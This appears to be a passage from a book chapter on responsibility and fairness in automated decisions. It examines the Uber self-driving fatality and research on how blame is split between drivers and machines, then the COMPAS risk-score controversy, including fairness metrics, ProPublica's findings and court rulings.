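The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected Herzberg about 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then changed its classification of her several times.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
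| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from the object's type and previous positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the previous positions. The sensors were tracking a woman walking across the road, but the software predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane.

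The software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted her path, because Uber's engineers had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed this way, since it trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

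### Why the car did not brake

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very sudden increase in braking. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The safety driver received no alert when the delay began.

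After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow the car gradually and sound an alert, even if hard braking would have softened the impact. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The suppressed second probably mattered less than it seems. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second when the emergency began and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, its speed on reaching her would have been

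$$v = \sqrt{u^2 - 2ad} = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 18 mph, which people survive far more often. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Within that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The more serious failure was in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when moderate braking would have been enough.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber thought the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. With the braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

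### What the safety driver and Uber did

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer too late to make a difference. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her at the time.

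It wasn't too dark for the driver to see Herzberg. When police recreated the scene at the same time of night, an officer could see a person at the edge of the road from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had made such inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber's self-driving unit also had no safety division or formal safety plan. A camera filmed the safety drivers, but managers seldom watched the recordings. In those they watched between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 people breaking the ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that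 anyone had checked this driver's recordings before the crash.

The driver had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. People tend to supervise a machine less carefully once it has worked well for a long time, a tendency the NTSB calls automation complacency. A company that asks someone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours should expect their attention to drift, though few people would think this excuses watching television.

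### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor safety practices as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine.

Only the safety driver was prosecuted. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) report that a county prosecutor's investigation cleared Uber of criminal charges. In 2020 a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and changed its software. In Uber's own simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg in time and avoided her.

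The safety driver may have served as what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, after which much of the blame fell on the operators, although the control room had given them misleading information.

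The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument only in part. The safety driver had more control than the operator usually has in that argument, since she had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal. But she had no control over the decisions to remove her colleague, switch off the Volvo's automatic braking and suppress the self-driving software's braking. Someone can think she deserved her conviction and still be troubled that nobody else faced a criminal charge.

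### When the car or the human errs alone

Experiments can test whether people blame the nearest human even when that person wasn't distracted. The simplest ones compare a crash caused by a human driver with the same crash caused by a self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues cite several, including Liu and colleagues (2019), Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Hidalgo and colleagues (2021). People judged the self-driving car's crash as more severe and less acceptable, and blamed the car more than they blamed a human who caused a comparable crash.

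By itself, this suggests that manufacturers have more to fear from public opinion than drivers do. But in many cars today, a human and a machine share control, and either may fail to correct the other's mistakes.

### When both err

Awad and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, studied this situation in five experiments, using stories about a car with two drivers. The primary driver drives, while the secondary driver monitors and intervenes if the primary driver makes a mistake. A human or a machine can fill either role. With Tesla's Autopilot, the machine drives and the human monitors, while with Toyota's Guardian system, the human drives and the machine can override her.

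A pedestrian dies in every story, in one of two ways. In a bad intervention, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver steers into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver errs. In a missed intervention, the primary driver keeps heading towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to swerve, so both err. The Tempe crash was a missed intervention with a machine as the primary driver.

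In the first experiment, 786 Americans each read about one of four kinds of car, whose two drivers were both human, both machine, or one of each in either order. They read about both a bad intervention and a missed one, and rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. Awad and colleagues averaged the two ratings.

For bad interventions, the driver who erred scored about 64 points higher than the one who didn't. Whether the erring driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. So the harsher judgment of a machine that crashes alone did not appear when a machine in a shared car made the only mistake.

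For missed interventions, people blamed the human more than the machine. They also blamed a machine less when its partner was a human, even though it had behaved the same way. Machines paired with another machine received an average blame rating of 68.0, while those paired with a human received 57.2 as the primary driver and 53.4 as the secondary driver.

The second experiment, with 779 people, used an ordinary car and a fully automated one instead of the cars with two humans or two machines. Participants gave the fully automated car, or its manufacturer, a score of 75.6 for failing to swerve. In a shared car, the score was 59.5 when the machine was primary and 48.5 when it was secondary.

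The third experiment changed the story to a sacrificial dilemma, in which staying on course kills five pedestrians and swerving kills one. The last two experiments returned to the simpler case in which the driver fails to intervene, but presented it as a news article and asked only about blame. The table shows how many more points the human received than the machine when neither swerved.

| Experiment | Participants in the comparison | Story | Extra points for the human |
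|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | One pedestrian or nobody dies | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | One pedestrian or nobody dies | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Five pedestrians or one die | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | News article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | News article | 2.6 |

The figure for the first experiment also includes the cars with two humans or two machines. All five differences are statistically significant, but the smallest came from the most representative sample. In that sample, the human received between 1 and 4 points more blame on a 100-point scale, allowing for sampling error.

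The fourth and fifth experiments had the same design, so the drop from 10.7 to 2.6 is probably due to differences between their participants. The fourth recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, as did the first, whose participants had a median age of 33 and 55 per cent of whom had a degree. The fifth used a national sample with a median age of 49, and 30 per cent had a degree. Awad and colleagues emphasise that 33 of 40 demographic groups in the national sample blamed the human more. The direction is therefore fairly consistent, but a difference of under 3 points is weak support for their warning that the public will under-react to faulty cars.

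They also see a parallel in press coverage of real crashes, which focused on the drivers. A 2016 Tesla crash supports this parallel better than Tempe, where journalists had good reason to focus on the driver. The Tesla driver died when neither he nor Autopilot braked for a lorry. Reports soon spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence of this.

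### Explanations for the reversal

Bonnefon and colleagues cite three later driving studies that also found more blame for the human after a joint failure, and say it is not yet clear why the pattern reverses. The experiments by Awad and colleagues count against the explanation that people blame whoever had the last chance to prevent the death, which in a car like Uber's is the human. In those experiments, the human received more blame than the car even as primary driver, and being the secondary driver had no consistent effect on blame.

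A more promising explanation is that people prefer to trace harm to a voluntary act. If someone drops a match in a dry forest, we blame that person, not the wind that spread the fire. A human who fails to brake may similarly draw blame away from a machine, because people are unsure whether anything a machine does counts as a voluntary act. This would explain why the same machine received less blame next to a human than next to another machine, but not why people blame a machine that crashes alone more than a human who crashes alone. That needs another explanation, such as a tendency to judge machines by outcomes and humans by intentions, or an expectation that machines should hardly ever fail.

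The method may also contribute, because people in the single-driver experiments can judge the human or the machine without comparing the two. Awad and colleagues' participants rated both drivers of a shared car, which encourages people to consider which driver was worse. Bigman and Gray found that people's answers about who should decide changed when they had to choose directly between a doctor and a machine. Researchers could test whether comparison matters here by describing the same joint failure to everyone but asking each person about only one of the drivers.

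It is unclear whether the reversal occurs outside driving. Awad and colleagues expect something similar when judges, doctors or soldiers work with machines, but Bonnefon and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence comes from cars. Even the harsher judgment of a machine that errs alone may not generalise, since people seem to be less outraged by discrimination when a machine is responsible. In the British dispute over livers, critics mostly didn't blame the surgeons, who can't move a patient up the list. Perhaps people blame the nearest human only if she could have prevented the harm. No experiment has tested this in medicine.

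### Benavides v. Tesla

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers when driver and car both fail. An American jury judged such a case in 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to the SUV.

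Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, and he admitted that he had been wrong to let his phone distract him. After a three-week trial, the jury found him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that the jury set compensation at $59 million for the death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. Tesla has to pay its share:

$$0.33 \times (59 + 70) \approx 42.6 \text{ million dollars}$$

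The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. McGee had settled separately. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million.

The jurors blamed the human more, as the experiments would suggest, but they were not lenient towards the manufacturer. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the result as a warning to Tesla that blaming the driver may not work with juries. The jurors may have been harsher on the manufacturer than Awad and colleagues' participants partly because they saw internal Tesla documents and heard how the company had marketed Autopilot, while the participants read only a few sentences about a car. The case may also have been unusually strong, since Tesla had settled many similar ones before trial and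 courts had dismissed others.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that the punitive damages have no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But a company's share of responsibility for a crash doesn't measure how badly it behaved. Two companies could each bear a third of the responsibility, one for an honest design error and the other for hiding a known defect, and most people would want to punish only the second. The appeal court, where the case was still pending in the summer of 2026, has to decide whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages under Florida law.

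Legislators may also change the rules. Electrek reports that a Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

### How safe people want the machine to be

A fully driverless car has no driver to share the blame, so its manufacturer can expect the harsher judgments that people make of machines that crash alone. Policy reports often suggest that self-driving cars should at least be safer than the average human driver. Most people want them to be safer than that before they will ride in one, partly because they think they drive better than average themselves.

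Bonnefon and colleagues describe a survey by Shariff and colleagues (2021) of a representative sample of US drivers. The median respondent claimed to be among the best 25 per cent of drivers, and estimated that two thirds of crashes would not happen if everyone drove as they did. Respondents also wanted a self-driving car to be significantly safer than themselves.

Suppose the average driver has 6 crashes over some very long distance. A woman who thinks her way of driving would prevent two thirds of crashes credits herself with 2. If a self-driving car has 3, it is twice as safe as the average driver, but she will consider it 50 per cent more dangerous than she is. If she is in fact average, she doubles her risk by refusing it. Suppose she also wants the car to have only half as many crashes as she does. The highest number she will accept is then

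$$6 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\right) \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 1$$

so the car must be six times as safe as the average driver. Her demand for a margin accounts for a factor of two, and her opinion of her own driving for a factor of three.

Some of this confidence may be justified, because most drivers can be safer than average if a reckless minority causes many of the crashes. If a tenth of drivers caused half of all crashes, the other drivers would crash at a little over half the average rate. The median respondent believed their own rate was only a third of the average. For nine tenths of drivers to have a rate that low, the worst tenth would have to cause 70 per cent of crashes.

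People are also strict with machines when they have no skill of their own to overrate. In the German survey, by Rebitschek and colleagues (2021), people thought experts got 20 to 30 per cent of predictions wrong but wanted machines to stay below 10. A machine would have to make half to two thirds fewer mistakes than people thought experts made. If, hypothetically, experts actually got 35 per cent wrong, a machine that got 15 per cent wrong would make less than half as many mistakes and still exceed that limit.

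Wanting self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers by some margin isn't necessarily irrational. A software fault can affect every car of the same model at once, and a careful driver who switches to a machine gives up control over her own risk. But Bonnefon and colleagues warn that waiting for perfectly safe cars would sacrifice thousands of people whom safer but imperfect cars could have saved. The typical motorist might still believe she drives more safely than a car that met the British standard of careful and competent driving.

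## COMPAS: risk scores in bail and sentencing

Some US judges see risk scores from a program called COMPAS before they decide on bail or a sentence. In 2016, critics charged that most of the program's harshest mistakes were about a single group of people, which can happen even when a program makes few mistakes overall. The two sides in the dispute that followed both had their numbers more or less right, but they disagreed about what makes a score fair.

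### What the score measures

Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells COMPAS to courts, jails and probation services. The full questionnaire has 137 questions about topics such as current charges, criminal history, family and housing, but not race. A shorter pretrial version has 12 items and takes ten minutes, including an interview, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *COMPAS Pretrial Case Manager*.

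COMPAS uses the answers to score the defendant from 1 to 10 on several scales. In Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), the scale for missing court depends largely on whether the defendant has missed court before, but also on unstable housing, so being homeless can raise a defendant's score. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are ranks, so an 8 means that the defendant scored above roughly 70 per cent of a comparison group, not that she has an 80 per cent chance of rearrest.

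The comparison data can be narrow. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) reports that Northpointe built its pretrial scale on 2,831 felony defendants from one county in Michigan. All of them had been released before trial, since nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed court. The scale is also used for defendants elsewhere, including some whom no judge in that county would have released.

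Courts use the scores at different stages. Broward County in Florida has used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Michigan has put them in the reports that judges read before sentencing. Its *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) describes their purpose as finding programmes that will reduce reoffending. That is different from deciding the length of a prison sentence, but the judge who decides the length also sees the scores.

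COMPAS scores predict new arrests moderately well. One way to measure this is to pair a defendant who had a new arrest with one who did not, and count how often the score ranks the first as higher risk. A useless score would do so half the time. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that COMPAS did so 66.4 per cent of the time in Broward County, and Northpointe's own study found 68 per cent. On essentially the same measure, the *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*, by the state's criminal justice agency (DCJS), found 71 per cent among people on probation. Northpointe has quoted a rule of thumb by which about 70 per cent or more is satisfactory.

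### ProPublica's analysis

ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept only the 11,757 assessed before trial. Its reporters matched names and dates of birth to public criminal records and checked who had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court dates. They had enough information on 7,214 people to compare predictions with outcomes, and treated any score above "low" as a prediction of rearrest.

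| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored low, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Had a new arrest, among those scored medium or high | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The disparity in the third row caused the scandal. Among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been scored medium or high risk. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as predictions of rearrest, the gap widened to three to one. Among defendants who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely than black ones to have been scored low risk.

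ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the news story based on this analysis, called the program "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" because 61 per cent of the people it marked as likely to reoffend were arrested again. That figure leaves out everyone with a low score. When they are included, COMPAS's predictions were correct for 65 per cent of defendants (64 per cent of black defendants and 67 per cent of white defendants).

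The data also contained a mistake. ProPublica meant to drop people it could not follow for two years, but it kept those among them who already had a new arrest. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake hardly affects the error rates by race, so the main finding holds, but it inflates the share of people with medium or high scores who had a new arrest. If the error rates stayed exactly the same, correcting the mistake would lower that share from 61 to about 52 per cent.

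### The reply, and why both sides could be right

Northpointe responded by citing the last row of the table. Black and white defendants with medium or high scores were rearrested at about the same rate, so a judge could interpret such a score the same way regardless of the defendant's race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the charge of bias in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that each score from 1 to 10 meant the same likelihood of rearrest in both groups, a property called calibration.

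Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings are not merely compatible. Given the different rearrest rates, Northpointe's result makes something like ProPublica's unavoidable. Four quantities are involved, and each applies to one group at a time:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who have a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as risky who have a new arrest.
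- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people with no new arrest whom the score flags anyway.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score fails to flag.

They are tied together by

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

This follows from the definitions of these rates. The people the score flags correctly make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives their share of those with no new arrest.

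Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have rearrest rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and the score has a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent in both. In group A, 500 people have a new arrest and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in all, 200 of them wrongly. That is 40 per cent of the 500 people with no new arrest. In group B, 300 people have a new arrest and the score flags 180 of them, so it flags 300 people in all, 120 of them wrongly. That is only 17 per cent of the 700 people with no new arrest.

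$$\text{A: } \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 0.6 = 0.40 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 0.6 \approx 0.17$$

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, among those flagged (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (FNR) | 40% | 40% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (FPR) | 40% | 17% |
| Flagged, in the whole group | 50% | 30% |
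| Correct predictions of both kinds | 60% | 76% |

A judge who sorted defendants by instinct, and whose suspicions proved right equally often in both groups, would face the same arithmetic constraint as software. The constraint disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

### A moral choice

Someone has to decide which inequality to accept, and Chouldechova lists the options. We could keep the PPV at 60 per cent in both groups and lower group A's false positive rate to 17 per cent. Under the identity, group A's false negative rate would then rise to 74 per cent, so the score would miss about 371 of the 500 people who are later rearrested, instead of 200. Or we could equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ. With a false positive rate of 30 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent in each group, 67 per cent of the people flagged in group A would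 be rearrested, compared with 46 per cent in group B. Members of group B could reasonably complain that courts were now detaining them on weaker evidence.

Different rows of the table matter to different people. A defendant who would not reoffend wants a low false positive rate. A judge doesn't know whether a defendant will reoffend, so she wants to know how often defendants flagged as high risk do. Potential victims have more reason to worry about reoffenders who aren't flagged. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

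Who is harmed by the score's errors also depends on how the court uses it. Suppose every defendant with a medium or high score gets an extra year. At Broward County's error rates, black defendants who were not arrested again would serve an average of 5.4 extra months, and white defendants 2.8. If those scores led to drug treatment instead, being flagged might be an advantage, and the concern would be defendants wrongly given low scores.

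One defence of unequal false positive rates is that they follow from real differences in risk. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, argue that forcing a score to ignore such differences could mean harsher decisions for some defendants or the release of more dangerous ones. This is a good argument if the base rates are right, but COMPAS predicts arrests, and not every crime leads to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015.

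Suppose half the people in each group commit a new offence, but police arrest all the offenders in group A and only 60 per cent of those in group B. The rearrest rates would be 50 and 30 per cent, as in the example, and the score would look equally reliable for both groups. But it would be rating group B as safer because police arrested a smaller share of its offenders. Nobody can tell from arrest records alone how closely this matches what happened in Broward County.

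### What laypeople choose

If the choice is moral, one could ask the public. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, asked 502 Americans to imagine a city considering a program to decide bail for people charged with non-violent crimes. Each participant compared two programs, each fair in one respect and unfair in another. The figures were based partly on ProPublica's.

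In one comparison, participants compared two programs. The first made correct predictions for 61 per cent of both black and white defendants, but wrongly denied bail to 45 per cent of one group and 24 per cent of the other. The second wrongly denied bail to 35 per cent of both groups, but made correct predictions for 79 per cent of one and 53 per cent of the other. More than half of the participants preferred equal rates of wrongful denial (56.8 per cent when the unequal figures disadvantaged black defendants, and 53.7 per cent when they disadvantaged white defendants), while fewer than a fifth preferred equal accuracy.

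Harrison and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the anger about COMPAS, but they define accuracy as the share of all predictions that are correct. Northpointe defended an equal positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people labelled high-risk who go on to reoffend. Participants therefore never chose between the two measures at issue in the COMPAS dispute. The program with equal rates of wrongful denial was also more accurate on average, at 66 per cent against 61 if the two groups are the same size, so some participants may have chosen it for its accuracy.

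In nine of the 12 versions of the survey, participants showed no significant preference, and at least 24.4 per cent favoured each side. Many also distinguished fairness from lack of bias. For example, a program that wrongly jails a third of defendants of every race is unbiased in one sense, but people could still call it unfair.

In other studies, the kind of fairness people want seems to depend on the field. Bonnefon and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that people want equal admission rates for university applicants, equal false positive rates for bail, and something closer to merit for loans. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks in their summary.

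The result on admissions comes from a study of crime and skin cancer predictions, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019), with 100 participants for each scenario. Participants saw two equally accurate algorithms' predictions for ten imaginary people, along with the actual outcomes, and chose the more discriminatory algorithm. The researchers used up to 20 such choices per participant to work out which definition of fairness each person seemed to follow. Demographic parity, under which the program flags the same share of every group, fitted 80 per cent of participants for crime and 73 per cent for cancer.

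Both studies concern criminal risk, so their disagreement probably comes from their methods. Srivastava and colleagues left equal false positive rates out of their main test, so no participant could be matched with that definition. Their participants could also see at a glance who got the bad label, but had to count to compare error rates. One explained a choice by noting that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", which is an objection to the predictions themselves, regardless of who later reoffended. When the researchers did the calculations for a further 20 people in each scenario, demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 people in the crime scenario, but only nine in the cancer scenario.

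*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presented participants with a loan officer who had $50,000 to divide between two applicants with different repayment rates. Participants generally thought it fairest to split the money in proportion to those rates. With rates of 70 and 40 per cent, that means about $31,800 and $18,200. A judge can't divide freedom between two defendants in this way, and the loan question doesn't involve error rates.

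In a second experiment with 1,800 people and the same repayment rates, participants thought an equal split was fairer than giving everything to the better payer, but only if the better payer was white. Saxena and colleagues interpret their results as support for affirmative action. The results are difficult to reconcile with definitions of fairness that require a program to disregard race once it has the repayment rates.

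People's answers also depend on what they think causes a difference in accuracy. Tong and colleagues asked 85 participants, recruited largely through an engineering department, student residences and data science groups, about a program that detects cancer in two races. When programs trained separately on each race were equally accurate, or when participants weren't told how accurate they were, participants preferred a final system with equal accuracy. When the separate programs were more accurate for one race, participants tended to think it fairer for the final system to keep that difference, though less so when it seemed to come from lopsided data. One question offered a system that was 88 per cent accurate for both races as an alternative to one that was 88 per cent accurate for one race and 78 per cent for the other. The equal system would have helped one race without hurting the other,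 so participants who rated it lower may have doubted that it was possible.

### How far the answers can guide design

These surveys can't settle which definition of fairness a court should use. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) found with 80 participants that even the way researchers present the results changes how fair a program looks. Experts disagree among themselves about which measure matters most in criminal justice, and so do members of the public. Bonnefon and colleagues' scheme for weighing expert and public opinion gives no guidance when both groups are divided.

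*A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) proposes building a new fairness measure for each setting, rather than asking people to choose among existing ones. The measure would be based on people's answers to paired comparisons, much as the kidney researchers derived scores from choices between patients. It would have the same problems as that method, including answers that change from one session to the next. Bonnefon and colleagues instead call for interactive simulations in which people could change a program and see who gains and who loses. That seems more promising for bail, since few people can work out in their heads that fewer wrongful detentions in one group will mean more missed arrests.

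For now, the surveys are most useful as a warning. A county that buys a score with equal positive predictive value but unequal false positive rates across groups will probably have to defend the unequal rates in public, and it can prepare to do so before a newspaper calculates them.

### Could untrained people do as well?

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid questioned whether COMPAS was worth having. They took 1,000 of ProPublica's defendants and wrote a short description of each, with sex, age and criminal history but not race. They then recruited 400 people online to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with each person judging 50. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right 67 per cent of the time, against about 65 for COMPAS. A simple formula with only age and the number of previous convictions did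 about as well. The participants were also more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for black defendants than for white ones, though they didn't know anyone's race.

Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem challenged this in 2020, in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They could reproduce the result, but only under favourable conditions. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, which let them learn how common rearrest was. Judges don't get this feedback, and participants did worse without it, especially at predicting violent crime, which is rare but which they predicted far too often. Statistical models also made better use of longer descriptions than people did.

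The original study still makes it hard to justify asking 137 questions if two facts predict rearrest about as well. But the study is not evidence that judges can do without a formula. Chouldechova, who does not defend COMPAS's effects, cites a large literature in which statistical tools are usually more accurate than professionals.

### Loomis and the advisory role

Harrison and colleagues also asked whether participants would rather have a human judge than either program. In eight of the 12 versions, a significant majority preferred the judge, with the share reaching up to 80.5 per cent. Most who gave reasons mentioned a judge's ability to look at the individual case. Bigman and Gray's earlier parole vignette, which let a computer make the decision, had provoked an even stronger reaction. In practice, courts treat the score as advisory. The leading case on what this requires is *State v.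 Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check how it produced his scores, and he said they described a group of people rather than him. He also objected that the program took his sex into account.

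The court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about minority offenders, and that nobody had yet tested the program on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin.

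The distinction is hard to apply in practice. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether a man can be supervised safely in the community, but if she decides he can't, he will probably go to prison. The warnings also don't specify how much to discount the score. A judge who reads that some studies found problems with the scores of minority offenders might subtract a point for a black defendant, ignore the warning, or ignore the score.

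### What judges do with the scores

The best evidence on this comes from Virginia, which in 2002 introduced a risk score for people convicted of non-violent felonies, meant to divert those at lowest risk of reoffending from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences before and after the change. In response, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they often departed from the recommendation and seemed to use the scores less over time, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

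Much of the departure concerned age. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises a risk score. In ProPublica's data, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score above "low", even after adjusting for their criminal records. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and Virginia's judges continued to do so.

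A judge may know that the 19-year-old is more likely to be back in court and still think he deserves the lighter sentence, so these decisions should not be counted as errors of prediction. A sentence has purposes that a forecast of rearrest leaves out, and judges can pursue them because the score is only advisory. For the same reason, a county can't expect the benefits projected by a simulation that assumes judges will follow the score.

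Bail is a narrower question, since the legal decision depends mostly on whether the defendant will return to court and avoid committing new crimes. Even so, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that releases in Kentucky rose only slightly after the state required judges to consider pretrial risk scores, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

### Risk scores today

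American courts continued to use risk scores after the controversy. A late 2024 version of *About Risk Assessment*, from the National Center for State Courts, listed a federal pretrial tool as in use in the federal courts and COMPAS as in use in New York. All 57 probation departments outside New York City use COMPAS, according to the New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services, and the results also inform court decisions on pretrial release and sanctions.

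The European Union has gone further than Wisconsin's warnings. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. Because of the word "solely", it also may not cover a score that a judge weighs alongside the evidence in a case.

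## Experiments with artificial judges and discriminating algorithms

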